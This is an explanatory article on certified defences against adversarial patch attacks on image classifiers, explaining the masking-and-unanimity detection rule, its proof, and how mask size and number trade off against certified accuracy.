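# Certified detection of adversarial patches by exhaustive occlusion and prediction voting

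## Adversarial patches and what a certified detector promises

An image classifier is a program, nowadays a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "cat". An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make the classifier assign the wrong label. The attacker leaves the rest of the image alone, so a person can still recognise what it shows. A certified patch detector defends against this attack by running the classifier on many copies of the image, each with a different region hidden, and raising an alert when the labels disagree. For some images, but not all, there is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can cause a wrong label without setting off the alert.

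### Printed patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. Researchers could already fool a classifier by changing every pixel of an image very slightly. An adversarial patch is conspicuous and works regardless of what else is in view, so the attacker does not need to know the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene. Once somebody has computed a working pattern, anyone can download and print it. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, add that the same pattern will work against every system that uses the same perception component, so the attacker does not need access to each system.

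In the best-known example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti. They computed the pattern from photographs taken at many distances and angles, with a penalty for colours that a printer reproduces badly. Their classifier, which was 91% accurate on a test set of American road signs, labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the photographs from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot in a car driving towards it. Without the stickers, it recognised the stop sign in every frame. The experimenters cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, and with more haphazard cropping the attack's success rate fell to about 70%.

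That was an academic classifier, and commercial systems have proved harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks meant to hide a sign from a car's camera. They used four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, although some succeeded every time against particular functions. This seems to be partly because these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach. Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four undefended networks labeled a real "Speed Limit 35" sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases when two printed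 bars covered about 19% of it.

Earlier attacks made faint changes to the whole image, which work badly outside the computer. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) lists four reasons: noise in the surroundings can destroy the changes, camera sensors can miss them, printers render them poorly, and nobody can repaint the whole background of a scene. A patch needs only a small area of surface, and its colours can be as strong as the printer allows. It does not have to be inconspicuous. Stickers on road signs are common, as McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minority Reports Defense*, and people neither misread the signs because of them nor hurry to remove them.

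### What the attacker may do

A proof needs an exact statement of the attacker's powers, which security researchers call a threat model. In the usual one the attacker picks one square region anywhere in the image, up to a maximum size, and sets every pixel inside it to any value at all. The maximum size and the shape together form the patch bound. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, write the result as

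x' = (1−P)⊙x + P⊙x''

Here x is the clean image, and x'' is any other image of the same size, from which the attacker takes the content of the patch. P is a grid with one entry per pixel, equal to 1 inside the chosen square and 0 outside, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula therefore keeps x outside the square and replaces it with x'' inside. A(x) is the set of all images the attacker can produce from x in this way, using any permitted square and any content.

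This set is too large to test exhaustively. A 5×5 square fits into a 32×32 image in 28×28 = 784 positions, which a defender can go through one by one. But the square's 25 pixels have three colour values each, and with 256 levels per value there are about 10^180 ways to fill a single position.

The attacker also knows everything about the defence, including the method, the network and its weights. This may overestimate what a real attacker knows, but it means the defence doesn't rely on secrecy.

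A guarantee against square patches also holds for any other shape that fits inside the square, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) note in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, because an attacker who may change every pixel in the square may also leave some unchanged. The stop-sign attack used several separate stickers, which *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes as "a collection of small rectangles". The threat model covers these only if one square within the patch bound encloses them all. The bound is also set in image pixels rather than centimetres on the sign, and a sticker takes up more pixels as the car gets closer. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) raise this limitation in their survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*.

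### Why researchers wanted proofs

The first defences against patches were heuristics that looked for signs of a patch and tried to remove it. For example, digital watermarking searches for dense regions of pixels to which the classifier's output is unusually sensitive, and blanks them out. Local gradient smoothing dampens the image wherever colours change abruptly from pixel to pixel, as they do inside a typical patch.

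Chiang and colleagues tested local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 42×42-pixel patches that the attacker could place only in the corners. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, the classifier still got 78% of the images right with smoothing and 56% with watermarking. They then tested attacks that took the defence into account. Attackers usually build a patch gradually, repeatedly calculating which small change to its pixels makes a wrong label more likely. Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing in that calculation. The blanking step has no usable slope, so for that step they calculated as if it left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 14% with smoothing and 13% with watermarking. With 60×60 patches, it was 3% and 5%.

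Accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper limit on a defence's worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might reduce it further. A certified defence gives a lower limit that holds for every attack within the threat model, including those nobody has thought of yet.

In the same paper, Chiang and colleagues built the first such defence for patches, using interval bound propagation. For a given patch position, the method lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and holds the other pixels fixed. It then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each number in the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the true label still exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer. The prediction is certified if this holds for every position.

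The intervals are loose, and the method greatly reduced accuracy. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, it certified 30.3% of the images, using a network that got only 47.8% right without an attack. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, soon raised these figures to about 57.6% and 83.8%. Their classifier takes a vote over many narrow strips of the image, and any one patch can touch only a few of them.

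### Detection and recovery

Both of these defences aim at certified recovery. A recovery defence certifies a clean image x with true label y if it provably outputs y for every image in A(x). The output is then correct whatever the patch, so no person has to intervene.

Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. A patched image is harmful if the base classifier, the ordinary classifier inside the detector, gives it a label other than y. A detector certifies x if it provably raises an alert on every harmful image in A(x). *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. An earlier paper by the same group, *CrossCert* (2024), counts a patched image as harmful if the base classifier labels it differently from the clean image, even if the clean image's label is wrong. The two definitions agree whenever the base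 classifier labels the clean image correctly.

The detection guarantee does not cover patches that fail to change the label, so the detector may or may not raise an alert on them. The guarantee also does not stop an attacker who is satisfied with triggering alerts. Xiang and colleagues observe that such an attacker can force the system to raise alerts constantly and never give an answer.

An alert is therefore only as useful as the fallback it triggers. Xiang and Mittal imagine a car that returns control to its driver. Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint where a classifier identifies faces or objects, and inspectors can check less closely whatever passes without an alert. Huang and colleagues argue that warning the driver makes more sense than risking an imprecise answer. However, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists frequent reliance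 on the fallback as a drawback of detection. Recovery is clearly better when no person or second system can take over in time.

For both guarantees, researchers compute certificates on clean test images whose true labels they know. A detector in use has only the input image, so it cannot determine whether that image is a patched version of one that would have been certified. A buyer of the system therefore gets a proportion, known as certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the base classifier labels correctly and for which the proof holds. Certified accuracy means little without the number of alerts on clean images, because a detector that always raised an alert would satisfy the definition of certified detection but be useless.

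### Test images and networks

Nearly all the measurements use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32×32 pixels, and the usual patch is 5×5, or 2.4% of the area. ImageNet has 1,000 classes; researchers usually scale and crop its photographs to 224×224 pixels and allow a patch of 32×32, or 2% of the area. Some papers also use ImageNette, an easier subset with ten of the ImageNet classes. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains images of road signs. Eykholt and colleagues trained a second classifier on it after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and their stickers made the classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the fixed positions.

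A 2% patch is a small square, with sides one seventh as long as the image's. By comparison, the bars on the "Speed Limit 35" sign covered about 18% of the sign. Huang and colleagues tested patch sizes from 0.4% to 25% and found that they could certify a smaller share of images as the patch grew.

The base classifier is generally one of two kinds of neural network. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each number a filter produces, called a feature, depends on a small window of pixels. The next layer combines neighbouring features, so the window widens from layer to layer. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. Xiang and colleagues put the receptive field of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, at 483×483 pixels. That is more than twice the width of an ImageNet picture, so even a small patch can affect all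 of the final features.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square tiles, often of 16×16 pixels, which makes 14×14 = 196 tiles for a 224×224 image. It turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. In the layers that follow, every token takes in information from all the others through a mechanism called attention, which gives a patch another way to spread its influence. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that patches harm vision transformers more than convolutional networks, and that transformers stay accurate when parts of the image are missing. Leaving parts out is also easy, because a vision transformer accepts almost any subset of the tiles as its input, as Li, Zhang and Xie (2022) point out in *ViP*.

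### The scheme in four steps

A defender who knew where the patch was could paint over it and classify the rest of the image. Since the defender does not know, McCoyd and colleagues (2020) covered every possible location in turn, making a separate copy of the image each time. At least one copy must then hide the patch completely, and the attacker cannot influence the label of that copy.

1. **Mask.** Hide one region of the image, for instance under a grey square, and do the same in other places until every patch within the patch bound would lie fully under at least one of the squares. Each hidden region is a mask, the whole collection is a covering mask set, and each mask produces one masked copy of the image.
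2. **Classify.** Run the base classifier on the full image and on every masked copy.
3. **Compare.** Check whether all the masked copies received the same label as the full image.
4. **Alert or answer.** If even one label differs, raise an alert. Otherwise stay silent and output the label they share.

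## The unanimity rule and its proof

Those four steps are what the detector does with each image it receives in use. Researchers issue the certificates earlier, by a separate procedure that they run on the labelled test images. In *PatchGuard++*, Xiang and Mittal print the two as separate algorithms, each with a confidence threshold. Without the threshold they come down to this, where f is the base classifier:

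```
DETECT(z)         z: any incoming image, patched or not
  a = f(z)
  for every mask M:
      if f(z with M hidden) ≠ a:  return ALERT
  return a

CERTIFY(x, y)     x: a clean test image, y: its true label
  for every mask M:
      if f(x with M hidden) ≠ y:  return "no certificate"
  return "certified"
```

Under the unanimity rule, DETECT checks whether every partly hidden copy of an image gets the same label as the full image. CERTIFY checks whether every partly hidden copy of a clean image gets the true label, and it never classifies the full image. A theorem then turns CERTIFY's result into a statement about patched images that nobody has made yet.

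### The theorem

Suppose CERTIFY(x, y) returns "certified". Then DETECT raises an alert on every harmful patched version of x.

To prove this, take any such image x'. As before, x' = (1−P)⊙x + P⊙x'', where P is a grid with 1s on the patch and 0s elsewhere. Each mask is likewise a grid M, with 1s in the hidden region, so the masked copy of an image z is (1−M)⊙z.

1. At least one mask hides the whole patch, because the patch is within the patch bound and the masks form a covering mask set. Call this mask M.
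2. Applying M to the patched image gives (1−M)⊙x' = (1−M)⊙(1−P)⊙x + (1−M)⊙P⊙x''. The last term is zero, since every pixel of the patch lies inside the mask. In the other term, the factor (1−P) blanks only pixels that (1−M) blanks anyway, so it can go. That leaves (1−M)⊙x, which is the masked copy of the clean image. The two copies are identical, pixel for pixel.
3. Identical images get identical labels from f. CERTIFY has already established that f labels this copy of the clean image y, so f also labels this copy of the patched image y.
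4. Since x' is harmful, f gives the full patched image some label other than y. The full image and the copy under M therefore disagree, and DETECT raises the alert.

Zhou and colleagues give essentially this proof in their report on HiCert, a detector that extends the unanimity rule.

Step 1 fails if the patch is larger than the patch bound, or if there is a second patch that the same mask does not cover. Step 1 is also why CERTIFY requires the correct label under every mask, because the attacker chooses where the patch goes and therefore which mask is M.

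Step 2 requires that the attacker change only pixels inside the patch, and that the fill for the hidden region not depend on what was there before. Plain grey meets the second condition. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts the detector to networks that label every pixel separately, and fills the hidden region with a second network's guess at the missing content. This also meets the condition, because the second network receives only the pixels outside the mask, so a patch under the mask cannot influence the guess. The masks must also be the same for the clean and the patched image, because a patch might be able to move masks that the detector chose by examining the image.

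Step 3 requires both procedures to use the same deterministic f. Retraining the network changes f and so invalidates its certificates, and CERTIFY must be run again.

The proof does not depend on how f works internally. It holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the masks, because the attacker still cannot change any visible pixel in the copy whose mask hides the patch. The theorem also holds for a poor classifier, but fewer images will pass CERTIFY. In *ViP*, Li and colleagues state a more general version that covers any kind of attack, provided that for every image and every attack of that kind, at least one of the compared classifiers gives the same label before and after the attack. A covering mask set meets this condition for a single square patch.

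### A worked example

Huang and colleagues illustrate *PatchCensor* with a 30×30-pixel image cut into a 3×3 grid of tiles, each 10 pixels wide. The patch is at most 5×5 pixels. Each mask hides a block of 2×2 tiles, and there are four such blocks, one in each corner of the image. A patch five pixels wide can overlap two adjacent columns of tiles but not all three, and the same goes for rows, so it always fits inside one of the four blocks.

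Suppose the image shows a stop sign and f predicts "stop" for the full image and all four masked copies. CERTIFY then returns "certified". The patch has 26×26 = 676 possible positions. For each position, at least one of the four masks covers the whole patch, so the prediction for that masked copy doesn't depend on what the patch contains.

An attacker puts a patch in pixel columns 8 to 12 and rows 3 to 7, across the border between the top-left tile and its neighbour. The top-left mask covers columns and rows 1 to 20, so it hides the whole patch. The top-right mask begins at column 11 and leaves three of the patch's five columns visible. The two bottom masks begin at row 11 and hide none of it. Suppose the attacker first uses the strongest possible patch, so that f outputs "speed limit" whenever any part of it is visible, and then tries a weaker patch in the same place that changes no label.

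| What f classifies | Clean image | Strong patch | Weak patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | stop | speed limit | stop |
| Top-left block hidden | stop | stop | stop |
| Top-right block hidden | stop | speed limit | stop |
| Bottom-left block hidden | stop | speed limit | stop |
| Bottom-right block hidden | stop | speed limit | stop |
| Result | certified | alert | silent, answer "stop" |

With the strong patch, four of the five labels are "speed limit", and the other one is correct. DETECT cannot tell that it is correct, because a clean speed-limit sign that f misreads in one masked copy could produce the same five labels. *CrossCert* notes that masking detectors in general can only warn and cannot determine which label is right.

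A patch that changes the label of one masked copy but not of the full image also triggers the alert, even though the label for the full image would have been correct.

All four masks hide a patch that lies wholly inside the middle tile. Such a patch can change the label of the full image, but the four masked copies will still be labeled "stop", and DETECT raises an alert because the labels differ. The rule as Li and colleagues write it in *ViP* would not raise an alert here. It compares the masked copies only with one another and outputs the label they share, which in this case is the correct "stop". The guarantee still holds under this rule. If all the copies of a patched image have the same label, it is the label of the copy that hides the patch, and for a certified image that label is the true one.

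### Wrong labels and changed labels

The theorem covers every wrong label, f(x') ≠ y. Papers that use the other definition of a harmful image prove that the detector catches every changed label, f(x') ≠ f(x). Zhou and colleagues' HiCert report lists *Minority Reports Defense*, *PatchGuard++* and HiCert itself as detecting wrong labels, and *PatchCensor* and *ViP* as detecting changed labels.

CERTIFY can certify an image against change if the true label y is replaced with f(x), the label that f gives the full clean image. Huang and colleagues prove this by starting from a patched image on which the detector raises no alert, so all its masked copies have the label f(x'). One of them hides the patch, so it is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, and that copy has the label f(x). Hence f(x') = f(x), and the patch has not changed the label. This is the earlier argument in a different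 order, but it does not use the true label, so researchers can run this version of the check on unlabelled images.

In the first paper on the method, McCoyd and colleagues call an image "certified safe" if no patch can change its label without detection, and "certified accurate" if that label is also correct.

The two checks give the same result on correctly classified images, where f(x) = y, and certified accuracy counts only these images. Certified accuracy is therefore the same under either definition, provided that the classifier and masks are the same. Zhou and colleagues rely on this in their experiments, where they use one implementation of the unanimity rule to measure certified accuracy for both *PatchCensor* and *ViP*.

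The definitions differ when f misclassifies the clean image. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cliff warning sign that the classifier mistakes for a sign lifting the speed limit. Without a patch, the masked copies disagree and the detector raises an alert. An attacker then adds a patch that makes all the copies agree on the wrong label. The alert disappears and the car receives a dangerous label, but the second definition does not cover this attack because the label of the full image has not changed. If all the copies share the wrong label from the start, the check against change certifies the image even though its label is wrong.

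Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may mislabel the copy that hides the patch. They reply that such errors come from the classifier's limited ability, that the attacker cannot influence them, and that developers can estimate how common they are before deployment. Zhou and colleagues object that this underestimates an attacker who knows the true label. Huang and colleagues seem right about images whose copies were unanimously wrong before the attack, since the system would have failed on them anyway. The cliff sign is different because the patch removes an alert that would otherwise have protected the car.

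Defining the guarantee in terms of harm does not by itself protect many more images, however. CERTIFY accepts a misclassified image only if f classifies every masked copy correctly. Zhou and colleagues found one such case among the 8,751 ImageNet images that their classifier got wrong. The detector raises an alert on such an image even without a patch, because f's prediction for the full image differs from its predictions for the masked copies. HiCert certifies more misclassified images by also using the classifier's confidence.

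### Soundness and incompleteness

CERTIFY is sound, meaning that if it certifies an image, every harmful patched version within the threat model triggers the alert. Yatsura and colleagues describe certified detection as having zero false negatives, which is true for patched versions of certified images but not for patched images in general.

CERTIFY is also incomplete, which means that an image without a certificate may still be safe. Suppose that f labels the clean stop sign correctly in the full image and in three of the masked copies, but labels it "yield" when the top-left block is hidden. This is plausible because each mask in the example hides four ninths of the picture. CERTIFY then issues no certificate. An attacker could put a patch under the top-left mask, and the copy that hides the patch would still be labeled "yield". If the patch also made f output "yield" for the full image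 and the other three copies, all five labels would agree and the detector would not raise an alert.

Such a patch may not exist. It would have to work in four different pictures at once, and in one of them it might be almost completely covered. For example, if the patch begins in column 10, the top-right mask leaves only five of its 25 pixels in view. The attacker also cannot choose the target label, which has to match the "yield" that is already there. The proof sets these difficulties aside and assumes that the attacker may be able to dictate the label of every copy in which the patch is not fully hidden, an assumption McCoyd and colleagues call "very conservative".

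They suspected that many of the images they could not certify were secure. How many are depends on the classifier and the images. With 32×32 patches, Zhou and colleagues later found attacks that raised no alert on almost all uncertified ImageNet images and on more than a quarter of those from the traffic-sign collection GTSRB. Zhou and colleagues know of no complete certified detector, apart from one that always raises an alert.

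Even an uncertified image has some proven protection, because the theorem applies to each patch position separately. Zhou and colleagues show that a harmful patch must trigger the alert if the classifier predicts the true label under at least one mask that hides the patch. In the stop-sign example, only the 100 positions that the top-left mask alone covers lack this guarantee. A harmful patch in any of the other 576 would still trigger the alert. The image gets no certificate because the attacker can choose one of the 100.

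A user cannot conclude that an input is safe just because the detector raises no alarm. Yatsura and colleagues guarantee that the label has not changed if both the clean image and the patched image pass the check. A detector in use has no access to the clean image, so it cannot verify the first condition. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) accordingly write in *MRCert* that masking-based detection gives no guarantee about inputs after deployment.

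If the detector raises no alert on the incoming image, a weaker guarantee still holds, namely that the clean original either has the same label or would have triggered an alert itself. The proof works in this direction too because the two images differ only inside the patch. A certified recovery defence rules out the second possibility, so a recovery certificate computed on the incoming image would confirm its label. *MRCert* attempts to provide such certificates by masking.

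Huang and colleagues suggest using certified accuracy to estimate how far to trust an answer that comes without an alert, assuming the images in use resemble the test images. An attacker who can choose which sign to patch may undermine this estimate by picking one without a certificate. Under the unanimity rule, a correctly classified clean image has a certificate exactly when the detector raises no alert on it. The attacker would therefore look for signs that the classifier labels correctly but that cause a false alert even without a patch.

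## How large the masks must be and how many are needed

The proof assumes that the mask set has the covering property, which a defender can check geometrically before running any classifier. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defines a mask set as covering a list of patch regions if each region lies entirely within at least one mask. If an attacker could put a 32×32-pixel patch only in the four corners of an image, four 32×32-pixel masks would be enough. In the usual threat model, the patch can be anywhere, and the defender has to choose between many small masks and a few large ones.

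PatchCleanser is a recovery defence that hides two regions at a time to find the correct label. Its method of placing masks works equally well for detection, and Zhou and colleagues use it in their detector HiCert.

### Covering a row of pixels

Suppose that an image is a single row of n pixels, numbered from 0, with a patch p pixels wide and masks m pixels wide. A mask that starts at pixel i hides a patch that starts at pixel j if i ≤ j ≤ i + m − p, because the patch must neither begin before the mask nor end after it. Each mask therefore deals with m − p + 1 consecutive starting positions of the patch. The next mask may start that many pixels further along but no more, or a patch could fit between the two without lying fully under either. If s is this distance, called the stride, then

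m = p + s − 1

The masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on. When the next step would carry a mask past the end of the row, the defender instead starts the last one at pixel n − m, so that it sits flush with the edge. This takes ⌈(n−m)/s⌉ + 1 masks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Masks of the same width as the patch have to move one pixel at a time, which takes five masks. If the masks are one pixel wider, the stride doubles and three are enough:

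```
pixel        0 1 2 3 4 5
mask at 0    # # # . . .
mask at 2    . . # # # .
mask at 3    . . . # # #
```

A patch can start only at pixels 0 to 4. The first mask hides patches that start at pixel 0 or 1, the second hides those that start at 2 or 3, and the third hides those that start at 3 or 4.

A defender with limited computing power can choose the number of masks first and calculate their size from it. For q masks per row, the smallest stride that works is s = ⌈(n−p+1)/q⌉, which then determines the mask width. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which extends these defences to classifiers that label several objects in one image, calls such settings security parameters because they trade robustness against running time.

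### The standard image

In two dimensions, the same calculation applies to each side of the image. A square mask hides a square patch if it covers the patch both horizontally and vertically, so q mask positions per side give q² masks.

On a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch has 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 possible positions along each side. The table lists some of the covering mask sets for this case. Xiang and colleagues measured that an undefended vision transformer takes 16.7 milliseconds to classify one image on a single graphics card. The last column is that time multiplied by the number of masked copies plus one, because the full image is also classified.

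| Mask width | Stride | Masks per side | Masked copies | Share of image hidden in each | Time, one copy after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 193 | 37,249 | 2.0% | about 10 minutes |
| 48 | 17 | 12 | 144 | 4.6% | 2.4 s |
| 64 | 33 | 6 | 36 | 8.2% | 0.6 s |
| 96 | 65 | 3 | 9 | 18.4% | 0.17 s |
| 128 | 97 | 2 | 4 | 32.7% | 0.08 s |

Going from the first row to the third cuts the computation by a factor of about a thousand, but each copy loses four times as much of the picture. Splitting the copies across several graphics cards shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. The detector can stop at the first label that differs, but it has to classify every copy before it can give an answer without an alert.

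Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks by default. With 64-pixel masks, the starting positions along each side are 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last step is only 28 pixels because a mask starting at 165 would extend past the edge of the image.

### Why 36 is the minimum for 64-pixel masks

No arrangement of 64-pixel square masks, regular or not, can cover every possible patch with fewer than 36 masks. There are 36 possible patches whose left and top edges are each at pixel 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 or 165. Any two of these have left edges or top edges at least 33 pixels apart, so together they span at least 33 + 32 = 65 pixels in that direction. A 64-pixel mask therefore cannot hide both, and each of the 36 patches needs its own mask.

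The argument works for any mask width m. Patches spaced m − p + 1 pixels apart cannot share a mask, and ⌈(n−p+1)/(m−p+1)⌉ of them fit along each side of the image. The PatchCleanser construction uses the same number of masks per side, so its 144 masks of 48 pixels are also the minimum for their size.

Because of the rounding, a single pixel can greatly change the number of masks needed. Masks of 63 pixels have a stride of 32, and six strides of 32 cover only 192 of the 193 patch positions. Each side therefore needs a seventh mask, which raises the total from 36 to 49.

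### What larger masks cost in certificates

Larger masks usually reduce the number of images that can be certified, because every masked copy must get the correct label. Xiang and colleagues measured this for their recovery defence, using a vision transformer, 32×32 patches and 5,000 ImageNet images. They certified 44.3% of the images with 4 large masks and 62.2% with 36 smaller ones, while accuracy on clean images was similar, at 82.7% and 83.8%. The recovery certificate requires correct labels under every pair of masks, so larger masks would reduce the share of images certified by a detector less.

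The gain levelled off as the number of masks grew, probably because the hidden share shrinks more slowly as masks are added. In the table, going from 4 masks to 9 reduces that share by 14 percentage points, whereas going from 36 to 144 reduces it by less than 4. The hidden share can never fall below 2.0%, because a mask has to be at least as large as the patch. If a 32×32 square can cover the object in the picture, some copy will always lack the object, however many masks the defender uses.

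A mask's effect on accuracy also depends on which part of the image it hides. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, built 6×6 grids of masks for GTSRB traffic signs. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, the formulas give a stride of 5 and masks of 9×9 pixels, each hiding 7.9% of the image. An ordinarily trained convolutional network misread about 3% of the signs when the masks lay at the border. It misread between 50% and 59% under the four masks over the centre, because these can hide the digits that distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 50 or 80.

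Saxena and colleagues also studied certified recovery, but errors under single masks matter just as much for detection. If one mask causes errors on 59% of the images, the unanimity rule can certify at most 41% of them. Using more and smaller masks would help, as would training the network on partly hidden signs.

### Masks made of tokens

A detector that uses a vision transformer can hide whole tokens instead of arbitrary squares of pixels. The masks must then align with the token grid, but the attacker can place the patch across grid lines.

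Huang and colleagues therefore count how many tokens a patch can touch. If the patch is W pixels wide, each token is P pixels wide, and the patch begins exactly on a grid line, it touches ⌈W/P⌉ tokens in a row. Moving it off the line can add one more. A patch thus touches at most

N = ⌈W/P⌉ + 1

tokens in each direction, and a mask of N×N tokens can always hide it. The detector slides this mask over the grid one token at a time. With T tokens along each side of the image, this makes (T − N + 1)² masked copies.

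For 16-pixel tokens and a 32-pixel patch, N is 3. A 224-pixel image has 14 tokens per side, so there are 12² = 144 copies, and each mask is 48 pixels wide. The second row of the earlier table has the same figures, but with a stride of 17 pixels instead of 16. By the pixel formula, 48-pixel masks with a stride of 16 would hide even a 33-pixel patch, so the token formula makes the masks one pixel wider than a 32-pixel patch requires.

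N changes only when W passes a multiple of P. A detector built for 17-pixel patches uses the same masks as one built for 32-pixel patches, and so certifies exactly the same images. At 33 pixels the masks grow by a whole token on each side, and certified accuracy drops abruptly. Huang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet at the upper end of each step, with a transformer that had no special training for missing tokens:

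| Patch width in pixels | Mask in tokens | Masked copies | Share of image hidden | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 2×2 | 169 | 2.0% | 72.0% |
| 17–32 | 3×3 | 144 | 4.6% | 67.2% |
| 33–48 | 4×4 | 121 | 8.2% | 61.9% |
| 49–64 | 5×5 | 100 | 12.8% | 56.4% |
| 97–112 | 8×8 | 49 | 32.7% | 37.1% |

Smaller tokens make the steps finer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 47-pixel patch. With 16-pixel tokens, it falls in the step that ends at 48 pixels, and the masks are 64 pixels wide and hide 8.2% of the image. With 32-pixel tokens, the step runs from 33 to 64 pixels, and the masks are 96 pixels wide and hide 18.4% of the image, but only 25 copies are needed instead of 121.

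In this scheme, larger patches need fewer copies because the mask grows while the stride stays at one token. The proof does not require a stride of one token, however. Masks of 4×4 tokens that move two tokens at a time hide every 32-pixel patch with 36 copies. These 36 masks are all among the 121 in the third row of the table, so any image that passes with the 121 also passes with the 36. For 32-pixel patches, they would therefore certify at least 61.9% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the 144 smaller masks. A detector that used them would process a quarter as many copies, and the share of images it certifies would fall by at most 5.3 percentage points.

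Detectors that mask the features inside a convolutional network face a similar counting problem, with windows of features in place of tokens.

### Rectangles, unknown shapes and several patches

A rectangular patch changes little. The defender applies the formula to height and width separately, and the masks become rectangles too.

Choosing mask sizes is harder if the defender knows only the patch's area. A rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224×224 image has at most 501 pixels, but it could be a 22×22 square or a line one pixel high across the whole image. A square mask large enough to cover the line would hide the whole image. Xiang and colleagues use six rectangles, with heights and widths of 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5 pixels, and show that every rectangular patch within the limit fits inside one of them. For example, a patch between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at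 most 38 pixels wide, because 13×39 is 507 pixels, which exceeds the limit, so it fits inside the 23×38 rectangle. The defender builds a covering mask set for each of the six rectangles and combines the sets.

With six mask positions per side, the four middle shapes take 36 masks each. The two long strips take 6 each, since they span the image in one direction, for a total of 156. The strips' masks also hide more of the image. To cover a strip 5 pixels high with six masks, each mask must be 41 pixels high and as wide as the image, which hides 18% of it. Each mask for a 22×22 square would hide 6%.

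A single mask may not hide two patches, but some pair of masks will, because each patch lies under one of the masks. If one mask hides both patches, any pair that includes it works. A set of 36 masks gives 36×35/2 = 630 pairs, so the unanimity rule compares the full image with 630 copies, each with two regions hidden. Three patches would require 7,140 copies.

Recovery needs twice as many masks per copy of the image as detection. Zhou and colleagues note in *MRCert* that a masking defence needs pairs of masks to detect two patches and sets of four to recover from them. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 sets of four different masks. For recovery from a single patch, Saxena and colleagues count 666 copies, 630 with a pair of masks and 36 with a single mask.

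### When the patch is larger than the bound

The covering property can fail if the patch is even one pixel too wide. Suppose the defender uses the 36 masks of 64 pixels, which are meant for patches of up to 32 pixels, and the attacker uses a 33-pixel patch. Each mask hides only 32 starting positions per side, but most of the masks are 33 pixels apart. No mask fully covers a patch whose left or top edge is at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131. These patches make up about 4% of possible positions, and an attacker who knows the masks can choose one of them. For a 40-pixel patch, the uncovered proportion is 34%, and no mask can hide a patch wider than 64 pixels.

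The guarantee still holds outside the gaps. The attack may also fail in the gaps, since a mask can cover all of the 33-pixel patch except a one-pixel strip along each edge that falls in a gap. Such a strip may well be too thin to change a label, but the proof does not cover this case.

The defender must therefore assume a patch bound before seeing any attack, and a cautious defender will set it high. Xiang and colleagues tested high bounds by building masks for up to four times the real area of a 32×32 patch. Clean accuracy barely changed, but the share of certified images gradually fell. For a token-based detector, doubling the bound from 32 to 64 pixels lowers certified accuracy from 67.2% to 56.4% (see the table above).

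### CertMask

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to recover the correct label with one round of masking instead of PatchCleanser's two. They arrange the masks so that at least k of them hide each possible patch, then take a vote among the predictions on the masked copies.

*Certified detection of adversarial patches by exhaustive occlusion and prediction voting* proves four theorems about coverage. The first states that a mask hides a patch exactly when the patch's centre is at least half a patch width inside the mask's edges. For a mask of width m and a patch of width p, the centre can therefore lie anywhere in an interval of length m − p. The second theorem uses this to show that covering a row of n pixels takes at least ⌈n/(m−p)⌉ masks. The third extends the bound to two dimensions and to k-fold coverage, where the minimum grows in proportion to k. The fourth shows that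 a simple grid, repeated k times, needs at most twice the minimum number of masks.

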